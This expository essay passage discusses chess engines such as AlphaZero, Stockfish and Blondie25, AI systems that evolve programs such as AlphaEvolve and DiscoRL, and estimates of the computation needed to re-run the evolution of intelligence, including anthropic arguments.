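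Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with an average result of 0.55 and a probability of 0.6, so that move's score is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.62. It has tried another move only 14 times, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so that move's score is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/15 = 0.70. The search therefore tries the less explored move next, in case it is better than its average so far suggests.

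AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, using the search to choose its moves. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had chosen and the result of the game. The improved network made the next searches better, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
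| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91 per cent of games |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61 per cent of games |

Stockfish was then the leading conventional chess engine. AlphaZero scored 57.45 per cent against it, a lead of only about 52 Elo points, because most of the games were drawn. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 60 million. But it did not use less computation, because each position required a pass through a network that performs more than a billion multiplications, and training took thousands of specialised chips.

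AlphaZero is mixed evidence about McCarthy's list. He was right that a program needs to select moves in Go, where a position can have as many as 361, and AlphaZero used its network's probabilities to do so. He also wrote that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary" for Go. Nobody programmed AlphaZero to divide up the board, though its network may have learned something similar.

A learned method may also resemble human thought more than Deep Blue's did. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human chess concepts, including measures of material and king safety, from the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero had learned these concepts from the rules and its own games. Some ways of understanding chess may therefore be useful to any strong player, human or machine.

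AlphaZero was more general than Deep Blue, since one learning algorithm could master three games. But it learned each game separately, and the chess player it produced could not play Go. It also needed exact rules, a clear winner and a way to play millions of games easily. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero's chess training equalled about 240 such lifetimes. This amount of trial and error is a reason to treat the claim about search with caution. Deep Blue needed far less of it because its builders supplied more chess knowledge themselves.

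### Learned judgement, with and without search

In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept its fast alpha-beta search and added a small neural network to evaluate positions, rather than copying AlphaZero. Yu Nasu had invented this kind of network for shogi. Moving a piece changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again, and can run the network millions of times a second on an ordinary processor. Stockfish became much stronger, and by 2024 its developers had removed the old hand-written evaluation. After 2020 it won most major engine tournaments, usually ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

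Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and removed the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second scoring each legal move in each position. They then trained a neural network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the resulting 15 billion or so scores. The network scored every legal move and played the best one, without exploring the opponent's replies.

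The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the site was 2299, perhaps because programs exploit tactical mistakes that people miss. When several moves were winning, the network could switch between plans without ever finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in those positions.

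This is strong evidence that very good chess does not require searching through moves during the game. But the researchers had moved the search from the game to the training, for which Stockfish produced 15 billion scores. At a twentieth of a second each, these took the equivalent of about 24 years on a single processor.

### How well general models play

The language models behind today's chatbots are broader than chess engines. They can write essays, prove theorems and program computers, but they have been surprisingly poor at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested a range of models and estimated their ratings on the chess.com scale, where the average user is rated 611 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player, is rated 2839. Only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average user.

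Newer models play better. *Game Arena* (2026) ran matches between ten leading models available in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325 on the project's own scale, while Grok 4 scored 773. These ratings come only from games between the models, so they do not show how well the models would play against people. AI companies have released much stronger models since February, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

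A language model can play chess far better with help from an engine. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Adithya Bhaskar, Jeffrey Cheng and Danqi Chen of Princeton describe Queen, a system they built by combining a small language model with a board-reading network from Leela Chess Zero, so that it can choose a move and explain it in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports ratings of 2697 for Queen and 2987 for the network alone. Without the network, the language model's rating fell to 514, and it lost all 32 of its games.

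So the narrow engine supplied the chess strength, and the general language model supplied the explanations. This is not necessarily a failure of generality, since a person who wants the best move also consults an engine, and a language model that can run programs could do the same. But the engines' superhuman chess and the language models' generality came from separate lines of work, and the first did not grow into the second.

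### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion from chess in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and eventually a method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes those systems. He called the lesson bitter because researchers wanted their own understanding to matter, and wrote that the chess researchers who lost to Deep Blue's approach "were not good losers". Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computers get faster.

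Sutton advises researchers to stop building human discoveries into AI systems and instead build systems that can make discoveries themselves. He supports this with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. People disagree about whether language models follow this advice, and Sutton doubts that they do.

Two developments in the history of chess programs fit his argument well. Full search beat the programs that imitated masters, and learned evaluation later beat hand-written evaluation. In both cases, human knowledge had helped for decades before it began to hold programs back.

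Deep Blue fits Sutton's account less well. Its approach was simpler than Pioneer's and based on search, as he says, but its designers put enormous effort into its 8,000 features and cared more about fitting them onto the chip than about raw speed. In 1997, the best way to beat Kasparov was to combine massive computation with as much chess knowledge as possible.

Alpha-beta pruning is a harder case, because people invented it and it sped up search enormously. To look 12 moves ahead with 35 options at each turn, plain minimax must score about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering needs about 3.7 × 10⁹, roughly 900 million times fewer. If computers double in speed every two years, the same gain from hardware would take about 60 years. The lesson is therefore wrong if it is taken to mean that only computing power matters.

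Sutton could reply that alpha-beta contains no chess knowledge. It works for any game in which two players with opposite goals take turns and can see everything, and he explicitly wants people to keep designing general methods of search and learning. This defence is reasonable, but it makes his lesson less helpful to someone looking for a shortcut to general intelligence, who would know to look for a general method but not how hard the right one will be to find. Sutton's four examples also come from fields where success was far easier to measure than it is for general intelligence.

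Today's engines still contain human chess knowledge. Stockfish uses null-move pruning, in which it calculates what would happen if the opponent got a free move. If Stockfish's position would still be excellent, it treats the real position as at least as good and stops searching it. This works because having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess. In some endgames every available move makes things worse, so programmers have to restrict the technique there. AlphaZero's designers likewise chose its network, search method and board representation.

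But Stockfish's developers no longer trust their own judgement about which ideas are good. When someone proposes a change, volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the old version and the new one, and the developers normally accept the change only if the results justify it. People still invent most of the changes to the search, but many sensible ideas fail this test.

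## Experiments that evolve chess programs and learning algorithms

Stockfish's way of testing changes is a little like natural selection, because each new proposal starts from the version that passed the last test. But the proposals are not random, since people usually have some reason to expect them to help. Stockfish also develops as a single line of versions, with no population of programs that could swap parts.

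Choosing between closely matched programs by having them play each other takes many games. Suppose a change adds two Elo points, which raises the new version's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.503 per game. If half the games are drawn, it takes roughly 60,000 games for that advantage to be twice the typical error from chance. This is practical for Stockfish's developers because a fair share of their ideas are good. An algorithm that changed the code at random could reject most of its attempts quickly, since they would not run, but it would need an enormous number of attempts to find one worth testing over 60,000 games.

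### Blondie25

In *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004) changed candidate programs at random and scored them by having them play one another, a method called coevolution. The program rated a position by adding up the values of the pieces, a bonus or penalty for the square each piece stood on, and the outputs of three small neural networks. The networks covered the two rows nearest the player, the two rows furthest away and the centre of the board.

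The pieces started with their standard values, and the bonuses for squares came from open-source chess programs. Only the networks started with random numbers. Each generation then went like this:

1. Ten parents each produced one offspring, a copy with small random changes to its piece values, square bonuses and networks.
2. All 20 players played ten games each against randomly chosen opponents, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
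3. The ten players with the highest totals became the next parents.

That makes 200 games per generation and 10,000 over 50 generations. The run took 36 hours on an ordinary computer, or about 13 seconds per game. The algorithm used only each player's total score, with no information about which moves had been good or even which games the player had won.

Fogel and colleagues ran the experiment ten times. Each time, the best evolved player beat the original program over 200 games, though the margin was statistically significant in only six runs. They named the best overall player Blondie25. In 120 games against the commercial program Chessmaster 8000, it earned a rating of 2437, compared with 2066 for the original program. That 371-point difference gives Blondie25 an expected score of about 0.89 per game against the original.

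The rating of 2437 is uncertain, as Fogel and colleagues acknowledged. Chessmaster's advertised ratings went above 2800, but independent testers had rated the program at 2517. The gain of 371 points is more reliable, because both versions faced the same opponent. But it comes from the best of ten runs, so a typical run probably gained less.

Blondie25 also played 12 games against Pocket Fritz 2.0, a handheld computer program of high master strength, winning nine, drawing one and losing two. *Further Evolution of a Self-Learning Chess Program* (Fogel, Hays and colleagues, 2005) continued the evolution through 7,462 generations. The resulting player won 13 games against Pocket Fritz, drew three and lost none. From this match, Fogel and colleagues estimated its playing strength at about 2650, up from 2550 for Blondie25. About 150 times as many generations thus raised the estimate by perhaps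 100 points, though such short matches measure strength only roughly. At the speed of the first run, the longer one would have taken more than seven months.

### Learning from grandmasters' moves

David, van den Herik and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs*, wanted to start from random values instead of sensible ones. They first calculated how long this would take with coevolution alone. If each of 100 players meets every other player once, a generation needs 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 games. At ten seconds per game, a generation would take 825 minutes, and a hundred generations would take about 57 days.

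They avoided most of this by comparing the candidates with human experts. They took 10,000 games by grandmasters rated above 2600 and picked one position from each, always with the eventual winner to move. They used half of these positions for training. Each candidate chose a move by looking only one move ahead, and the algorithm counted how often its choice matched the grandmaster's. A candidate's fitness was the square of this count, so one with 1,600 matches was four times as likely to reproduce as one with 800.

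A run of 200 generations took about two hours, or about 36 seconds per generation. Coevolution took 825 minutes per generation, more than 1,000 times longer. The average candidate's matches with the grandmasters' moves rose from about 800 to about 1,500 out of 5,000. The best candidate matched the grandmasters in 32.4 per cent of the training positions and in 30.4 per cent of the 5,000 positions that David and colleagues had kept back, so it had not just memorised the examples.

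They repeated this ten times and then let the ten winners coevolve for 50 generations, which took about another 20 hours. Coevolution was practical by then because there were only ten players, all already good. Finally, a separate genetic algorithm adjusted the search using 879 chess puzzles with known answers. It scored candidates by how few positions they examined before finding the right move, which gives more information than marking each answer right or wrong.

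David and colleagues played the finished program against three leading commercial engines and Crafty, whose predecessor had twice been world computer champion. Each draw counted as half a point.

| Opponent | 300 games, 5 minutes per side | 100 games, 1 hour per side |
|---|---|---|
| Crafty | Won 181.5–118.5 | Won 61.5–38.5 |
| Junior | Lost 133.5–166.5 | Lost 41–59 |
| Fritz | Won 162–138 | Won 51.5–48.5 |
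| Hiarcs | Won 180.5–119.5 | Won 58.5–41.5 |

The final program also beat a version made without coevolution by 180 to 120, a lead of about 70 Elo points. So selection through games improved the candidates further after they had learned from people.

The algorithm settled on values of about five pawns for a knight and about 17 for a queen, instead of the usual three and nine. The program often sacrificed pawns for a better position, and David and colleagues thought it had learned this from the grandmasters.

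### What people supplied

David and colleagues wrote that their program had essentially no skill at the start beyond the rules. This is true of the program's numbers but not of the rest of it, which came from an experimental descendant of Falcon, an engine that had played in three world computer championships. *Simulating Human Grandmasters* (David, van den Herik and colleagues, 2017) lists the search techniques that people had built in, including null-move pruning and several rules for following important lines further.

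| | Fogel and colleagues | David and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Alpha-beta to a set depth, further after captures and checks | Alpha-beta with most of the standard refinements |
| What to look for in a position | Pieces, squares and three chosen areas of the board | 35 features, such as a rook behind a passed pawn |
| Starting values | Standard, except in the networks | Random, within ranges that people set |
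| Human examples | Opening and endgame databases | Grandmasters' moves and solved puzzles |
| What evolved | Piece values, square bonuses and networks | Weights for the features and 18 search settings |

The first generation in David and colleagues' experiment shows how much this head start helped. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, so a player choosing at random would pick the grandmaster's move about 3 per cent of the time. Candidates with random weights picked it 16 per cent of the time. Because all the weights were positive, even these candidates gave pieces a positive value and would take an undefended enemy piece.

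The evolved settings were also tiny, at 224 bits for the evaluation weights and 70 bits for the search settings, or less than 37 bytes in total. People wrote everything else. Byrnes's standard is whether the engineers or the automated search did most of the design. By that standard, both chess programs were human designs that evolution improved.

David and colleagues knew of nobody who had successfully coevolved a chess program from fully random values without prior knowledge, and nobody seems to have published a strong program evolved this way since. Neither *Phoenix* nor AlphaZero is an example, because *Phoenix*'s algorithm evolved only the numbers in some tables and AlphaZero learned by gradient descent instead of mutation and selection.

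Computing time is probably not the reason. A hundred processors could share the games and cut the 57 days to about 14 hours, and the 495,000 games are far fewer than the 44 million that AlphaZero played. Gradient descent worked so well that researchers had little reason to try the slower method. The chess experiments therefore don't test the designer reading's assumption about how much computing it takes to breed a chess player from random instructions. They show that evolution can be quick and effective when people have already narrowed the search to a few dozen well-chosen numbers.

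### Letting a language model propose the changes

Researchers at Google came much closer to starting from nothing in a 2020 project called AutoML-Zero. They evolved learning algorithms from empty programs, using only basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and later some refinements that people also use. The result was striking, but the tasks were small and most of what the search found was already known.

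Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that starts from much more. It keeps a database of programs and repeatedly shows some of the promising ones to language models, which suggest changes to the code. The system then runs and scores the new programs, and uses the scores to help choose which ones to build on next. It uses a fast model to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce better ideas.

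The language model matters because random changes to code are nearly always useless. The average cost of finding an improvement is

(cost of proposing a change + cost of scoring it) ÷ chance that the change helps.

Suppose a function is 200 characters long, each character could be any of 50 symbols, and an improvement requires changing two particular characters at once. There are about 10,000 possible single changes and about 50 million possible pairs. If scoring each candidate takes one second, random search will need about 50 million seconds, or 19 months. Now suppose a language model takes 30 seconds to write a proposal but proposes the right change once in every 100 attempts. Including scoring, it will need about 3,100 seconds, or 52 minutes. These figures are invented, but they show how a source of variation that needs more time and computation per proposal can greatly reduce the total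 for the search.

The language model's good guesses come from training on code and mathematics that people wrote. The model serves the same purpose as the grandmasters' games did for David and colleagues, but covers far more subjects. The sum above also leaves out training the model. This omission is reasonable for a company that already has a model, but not for someone estimating how much search it takes to reach general intelligence from scratch.

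AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

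AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that it uses. One important piece of code became 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. That code must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so no improvement to it could save more than that. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, a job that had taken people months.

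People still have to set the goal, and part of the design work has moved from writing the solution to specifying what counts as one. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem and a starting program. The user also typically supplies the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes as the fitness function. Google DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments took hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the scoring until the solutions were valid.

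### What the coding systems change

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each with 100 rounds, on problems in mathematics and competitive programming. A run produced only about 90 different programs on average, whereas a single run of David and colleagues' first stage scored 20,000 candidates, so good proposals do reduce the number of trials.

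Many of the changes were modest, and the most common kind adjusted numerical settings, much as the chess experiments had. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. The changes most likely to raise the score were rarer ones, such as adding an outside software library, making the code more efficient or restructuring the algorithm.

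In another test, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard tuning method to adjust only their numerical settings. With just 24 trials per program, tuning matched or beat the run's final score for 13 of 15 programs. On these problems, a much simpler method could have replaced the later rounds of evolution. The early rounds may still have been valuable, because they produced programs worth tuning. The study did not include AlphaEvolve, which may do better over longer runs.

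### Evolution at the scale of modern networks

Evolution has also become a more practical way to train large neural networks directly. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores the copies, and shifts the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored well.

The earlier example of gradient descent, with one number *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)², shows how this works. If *w* starts at 1 and the noise is +0.5 and −0.5, the copies are at 1.5 and 0.5, with errors of 2.25 and 6.25. The error falls by 4 as *w* rises by 1, so the estimated slope is −4, the same slope that gradient descent would calculate. Two trials are enough for one number, but with a billion numbers the estimate is very noisy unless there are many trials, because each trial still gives only one score.

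The noise also takes up a lot of memory. A network layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs contains about 16.8 million numbers, and each copy needs a random change to every one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that, in its simplest form, builds this noise by multiplying two random lists of 4,096 numbers. It needs about 2,000 times fewer random numbers per copy, which makes evolution strategies usable on networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

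The saving seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, under simplifying assumptions, it increases the random error in the estimate for a layer of this size by only about 0.1 per cent. They also developed a version that scores each random direction once instead of twice. In 14 experiments on models with up to 14 billion adjustable numbers, this version did better than EGGROLL in 11 and never significantly worse, given the same running time.

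These experiments fine-tuned existing language models, so they do not show that evolution could have trained such models from scratch with a reasonable amount of computation. An evolution strategy needs only the final score, which makes it most attractive where gradient descent cannot work. Gradient descent has to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, which is impossible if the network passes its results through an ordinary program such as a calculator.

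### A learning rule that people did not write

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and an update rule determines how each experience changes the program. People normally write that rule. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) instead used a neural network as the rule, starting with random values. They had a large population of agents play video games and used the same rule to update them all. They then calculated which changes to the rule would have made the agents learn better, made those changes, and repeated the process.

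The result, DiscoRL, matched or beat the best existing rules on several sets of games, including games not used to discover it. Like evolution, the discovery method used a population and an outer search over ways of learning, but it improved the rule by gradient descent, which avoids the main inefficiency of random mutation.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that the most broadly trained version of the learning rule took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, or about 14 years of work for a single core. An earlier version needed about 34 billion steps of play across 57 games. This is a lot of computation for a research project but not for a leading AI company, which would have to do it only once because the finished rule can train new agents.

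Another approach uses a language model to write the update rule. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), each candidate is a complete rule written as code, while the network's structure and the training loop stay fixed.

### Clune's case and Byrnes's case

Clune expected results like these. In *AI-GAs*, he argued that researchers who build a general AI by hand will have to find dozens or perhaps hundreds of components and make them work together. The components can interfere with one another, and a machine with so many parts that are hard to understand would be hard to debug. He pointed to computer vision, where people first wrote programs by hand, then designed visual features for learning systems to use, and after 2012 let networks learn the features too. He expected that learning algorithms would also come to be learned instead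 of designed by hand. He also noted that evolution is the only process known to have produced a general intelligence, though it took an enormous amount of computation.

Byrnes drew the opposite lesson from history. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he wrote that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and that automated search had only adjusted settings within them. He knew of no exceptions that had produced state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL now looks like one. Its search began with a random rule, and the researchers had to study the finished rule to discover that it had learned to anticipate events such as large rewards. This weakens Byrnes's historical argument, although people still designed the agents, the form of the rule and the outer search, and the evidence that the rule works comes mainly from games.

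Byrnes also argued that learning algorithms take too long to run for an outer search to try many of them. If each trial takes a month and reveals only which of two versions is better, ten years of trials yield 120 bits of information. That is less than half of the 294 bits needed to specify the settings in David and colleagues' chess program. Byrnes expected programmers to study each result and think about what to change, instead of waiting for a search to finish.

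Running trials in parallel would help. DiscoRL's rule also worked well for agents that were much larger and had much more experience than those used to discover it, so a search can sometimes use small, quick trials. This may not work for general intelligence, because short trials would miss any ability that appears only after months of learning.

Byrnes's last practical objection was that the finished program would run slowly. A search that can only adjust a neural network has to build everything from the network's own operations, which are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. If the design needs to sort a list, the network will do it far more slowly than ordinary code would. Byrnes thought the slowdown could be many orders of magnitude. This objection does not apply to AlphaEvolve, which writes ordinary code and is often used to find faster programs.

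AlphaEvolve is harder to place in this dispute. Engineers choose the problem, write the test and can read the answer, much as in what Byrnes called the usual engineering approach. But the search sometimes produces ideas that the engineers did not have. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described one of its circuit designs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next AI chips. Pelleriti and colleagues' results suggest that such ideas are a small part of what these systems produce. For now, the evidence favours Byrnes's view that people do most of the design, but also Clune's view that design is becoming more automated.

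Neither Clune nor these experiments have solved the problem of what to select for. *AI-GAs* repeats an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagined breeding bacteria for high scores on intelligence tests, when every bacterium would score zero. Clune thought self-play in a fixed world has a different limit, because a player that only practises Go will never learn to drive or write poetry. He therefore wanted algorithms that invent new training environments as the learners improve, and considered this the hardest part of his plan.

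Gaspard tried a small version of this idea by using random neural networks as games. A search like DiscoRL's, run on 16 of these games, found a learning rule. In all 26 games tested, including six designed by people, agents learned better with this rule than with the random one the search started from. The search used about 225 million steps of play, roughly 150 times fewer than the earlier version of DiscoRL. But DQN, a human-designed learning method published in 2015, did better on all six human-designed games. Gaspard could not tell whether the rule needed more training or a wider variety of games.

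## Estimates of what it would cost to repeat evolution

The evolved chess programs started from engines that people had written, so they do not show how much computing it would take to evolve a general intelligence from almost nothing. Several people have tried to calculate this by estimating how much computing all the brains in evolutionary history did. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on guesses about how wasteful evolution was. It also assumes that evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, which is hard to check.

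### Two arguments from evolution

Shulman and Bostrom asked whether human evolution gives people a reason to expect human-level AI. Their argument from problem difficulty goes like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.
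5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1, and Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant premise 4. Accepting premise 3 requires confidence in engineers, but too much confidence makes the argument pointless, because someone who expects engineers to solve even extremely difficult problems can predict AI without mentioning evolution. The argument is therefore useful only to people who think engineers can match blind selection but are not sure they can do much better.

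The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but relies on fast computers instead of clever engineers. Its added premise is that computers will soon be able to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as it took to produce human intelligence. People could then get similar results by running genetic algorithms. This version requires much less insight from the builders, but it needs an estimate of how much computing the search would take.

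### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom left most of evolution out of their estimate, starting from the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to re-evolve the chemistry that powers living cells. Skipping that stage greatly reduces their estimate, because the world contains 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells but only about 10¹⁹ insects. Shulman and Bostrom also counted neurons instead of animals, because testing a candidate's intelligence probably means running its brain.

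- **Insects:** 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, have 10²⁴ neurons. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
- **Other animals:** Allowing ten times as many neurons for everything from birds to tiny crustaceans gives 10²⁵. Early humans barely affect the total, because fewer than 10⁷ people with under 10¹¹ neurons each had fewer than 10¹⁸.
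- **Time:** To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer must run a billion times faster than life did. That is equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.

The last step is to multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on how much detail matters.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
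| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Many separate compartments in each neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The top figure matches their inputs, but the bottom one seems too low by a factor of 1,000. It would require simulating each neuron with only a thousandth of a FLOPS. They may have counted the reduction from using abstract models twice. Their inputs should give a range of 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴.

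The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, computing power would increase tenfold about 15 times in a century, to almost 10³¹ FLOPS. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

### How much of the search was waste?

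A programmer would not need to repeat everything evolution did. Natural selection favoured intelligence only when it helped animals to survive and reproduce, and the drawbacks of a larger brain often outweighed the benefits. An animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Populations got stuck with designs that no small change could improve, even when a very different design would have been better. A programmer could notice this and change the search, or give the candidates a series of intelligence tests that gradually got harder.

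Shulman and Bostrom thought these improvements would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they could not say whether by 5, 10 or 25. Reducing 10³⁴ FLOPS by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10²⁹, equivalent to ten trillion K computers. Reducing it by 10 leaves 10²⁴, or 100 million K computers, and reducing it by 25 leaves 10⁹, which a cheap phone can manage.

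The range is so wide because the effects of separate improvements multiply. Suppose a programmer could make five independent improvements, each of which might cut the computation needed by a factor of between 10 and 100,000. Together they would cut it by between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude. To narrow this range, researchers would need to know how each improvement affects a search that ends in general intelligence, and nobody has completed such a search on a computer. Experiments on smaller problems may be a poor guide, because a change that speeds up the evolution of a chess-playing program could make no difference to the evolution of language.

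Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings in computing power would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed. That leaves the argument from problem difficulty, which doesn't require an estimate of computing power but still depends on premise 2.

### Every civilisation finds that it evolved

An observation selection effect weakens the common-sense argument for premise 2, that intelligence can't have been that hard to produce because evolution did it. This effect is a bias that arises because only worlds that produced observers can be observed. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets that have life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. If the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a programmer who faithfully reran the history of life would almost certainly get no intelligence.

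Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The Self-Sampling Assumption is that people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption is the further claim that people should treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom use a story about a fair coin to compare the two. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

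Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, you start by thinking heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 per cent of people are. Finding that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, you start by thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your room number then cancels this out, and the two are equally likely.

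Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because all evolved intelligent beings find that they evolved, whatever the odds were. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, it is overwhelming evidence that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, since 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets would have observers like us if that were true than if evolving intelligence were hard. Even if all the biological evidence favoured the hypothesis that it is hard by a trillion trillion to one, the odds against that hypothesis would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to one.

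That is a suspiciously large conclusion to draw about biology while ignoring nearly all the biological evidence. The Self-Indication Assumption also implies that anyone who assigns a nonzero probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. Some philosophers accept this, but it is a good reason not to rest premise 2 on the assumption alone.

The assumption does not favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, either. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that their own took billions of years. If it were also common, aliens might have colonised the Earth before people could evolve.

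### What crows and octopuses add

People who use only the Self-Sampling Assumption can still learn from events that were not necessary for observers to exist. Suppose echolocation evolves either on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, and you initially think the two equally likely. Bats echolocate, and human existence did not depend on it, so finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals outside the human lineage.

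The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number.

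This is good evidence that getting from a worm's nervous system to learning, memory and tool use does not take extraordinary luck. But the luck could have come earlier. Shulman and Bostrom took nervous systems to have evolved only once, and all these animals inherited them. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the ancestor already had. It might also be impossible to build a crow's brain up into one as intelligent as a human's.

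Critics of the comparison with aeroplanes can also point out that powered flight evolved at least four times but human-level intelligence only once, which suggests that general intelligence, unlike flight, does not have many solutions. The usual reply is that many components of intelligence evolved repeatedly, as octopuses and crows show. This is right, but it does not cover the step from a crow's abilities to a person's, which may be the hard part.

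A second reply is that the existence of only one technological species on Earth is weak evidence that the last step was hard. Flying insects did not stop birds and bats from evolving, but people have driven many species extinct and occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even if intelligence evolves easily. This removes a reason to think the last step was hard, but it is not evidence that the step was easy.

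### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The timing of evolution gives some information about the last step. A step is hard if it would take, on average, longer than a planet can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied what happens when evolution has to complete several hard steps in order. The chance of completing *n* of them within time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. So among the planets that finish in time, the share that finish within the first 80 per cent of the period is about 0.8ⁿ.

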